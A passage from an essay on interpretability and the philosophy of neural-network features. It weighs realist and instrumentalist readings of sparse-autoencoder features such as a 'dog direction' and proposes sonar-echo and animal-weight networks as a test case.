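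He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may look up a stored rule for moving a knight, but applying a rule can't always require looking up another. At some point the player just has the ability, which Dennett calls *tacit* representation. Similarly, a network might sort dogs from other animals through many small tendencies, none of which is a dog direction. Failing to find the direction in one network would be weak evidence that the network does not represent dogs at all.

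Smith's argument undermines the hope that features are what networks are ultimately made of. It is no objection to a dog direction that researchers have already found and tested, because Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions.

Other writers draw openly instrumentalist conclusions from the fact that several lists of features can fit equally well. *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent* reports that even one SAE's list can explain the same activations in different ways, with equal sparsity and equal error. To see how, suppose that a list has entries for "small dog", "big dog", "small cat" and "big cat", and that each direction is the sum of a size and an animal. Then

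small dog + big cat = big dog + small cat

because both sides add up to small + big + dog + cat. Each description uses two features and rebuilds the activations perfectly, but they describe different pictures.

Siyu Yao and Amit Hagar, in *Searching for Features with Artificial Neural Networks in Science and Non-Uniqueness*, consider scientists who train a network on some system and then study the network to learn about that system. They distinguish features in a network's parameters, features that appear when scientists apply a diagnostic tool, and features of the real world. Even networks trained on similar data for the same task yield many conflicting candidates for the first two kinds, with many ways to interpret them. For example, a diagnostic image may look like a dog's ear even though the network is also responding to the background around it. In a case from cosmology, different methods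 of analysis gave conflicting results, and both the dense peaks and the voids in the distribution of matter may have carried useful information.

Scientists can use what they already know about dogs to choose between the candidates, but they often can't do this when the aim is to discover something new. Yao and Hagar conclude that features found in such cases shouldn't count as evidence about the world, and that scientists should use them only as instruments and be open about the choices they made. This is perhaps too strict, because if several methods and several networks all pointed to voids, that would remove some of the conflict their argument depends on. But they are right that the lack of prior knowledge is a problem. Agreement on "dog" impresses us partly because we already knew about dogs, and we would have no such knowledge to support a heron-and-reeds feature that nobody expected.

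Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of SAEs, and call an SAE's list of features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" in which each category can be divided further. One researcher might then use a single feature for dogs and another a separate feature for each breed, and neither would be wrong. But an instrumentalist still has to explain why some SAE features reappear in nearly every run. The natural answer is that the network's activations are concentrated along those directions, but an instrumentalist who gives that answer grants most of what a realist about network parts wanted.

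### Echoes and doses

We could learn more about these disagreements by changing the networks' training data and task. Suppose one network learns, without labels, to predict the echoes that automatic sonar devices record in parks and fields. Another sees ordinary photographs of animals but only has to estimate their weight, so that a vet can set a drug dose. The table shows what each position suggests about a dog feature. Most of the entries are inferences from the positions, not predictions their supporters have published.

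| Position | Echo network | Weight network |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic hypothesis | "dog" information appears if echoes carry enough of it | no firm prediction, as the task is too narrow |
| Natural abstractions | the information appears if the echoes meet the two conditions | no guarantee, as the network needn't explain the pictures |
| Convergent abstraction | groups based on shape and movement; "dog" only if it helps prediction | mostly groups based on size |
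| Human-scale world | "dog" is less likely, as nobody chose the scenes | the pictures still favour "dog", but the task doesn't |
| Content-based criticism | a matching direction may be about dogs or about anything that echoes like one | the direction may mean "about 20 kilograms" |
| Instrumentalism | whatever list is useful for echoes | whatever list is useful for weights |

The echo network is a more informative test than the weight network. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that do well at many tasks, and say that a special-purpose system may take shortcuts, so the lack of a dog feature in the weight network would not count against them. Suppose that realists about the world give the echo network an 80% chance of developing a dog feature, and that people who attribute the agreement to human habits of recording give it 30%. Finding the feature would favour the realists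 by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7 to 1, and not finding it would favour the others by 0.7 / 0.2, or 3.5 to 1.

To make their hypothesis testable, supporters of convergent abstraction would have to say in advance which pressures matter. Otherwise, if the dog feature appeared, they could say that the pressures were similar enough, and if it didn't, that sonar was too different. They might predict, for instance, that a dog feature will form in networks that must anticipate how an animal will move next, whatever their sensors, but not in networks that only have to estimate its weight.
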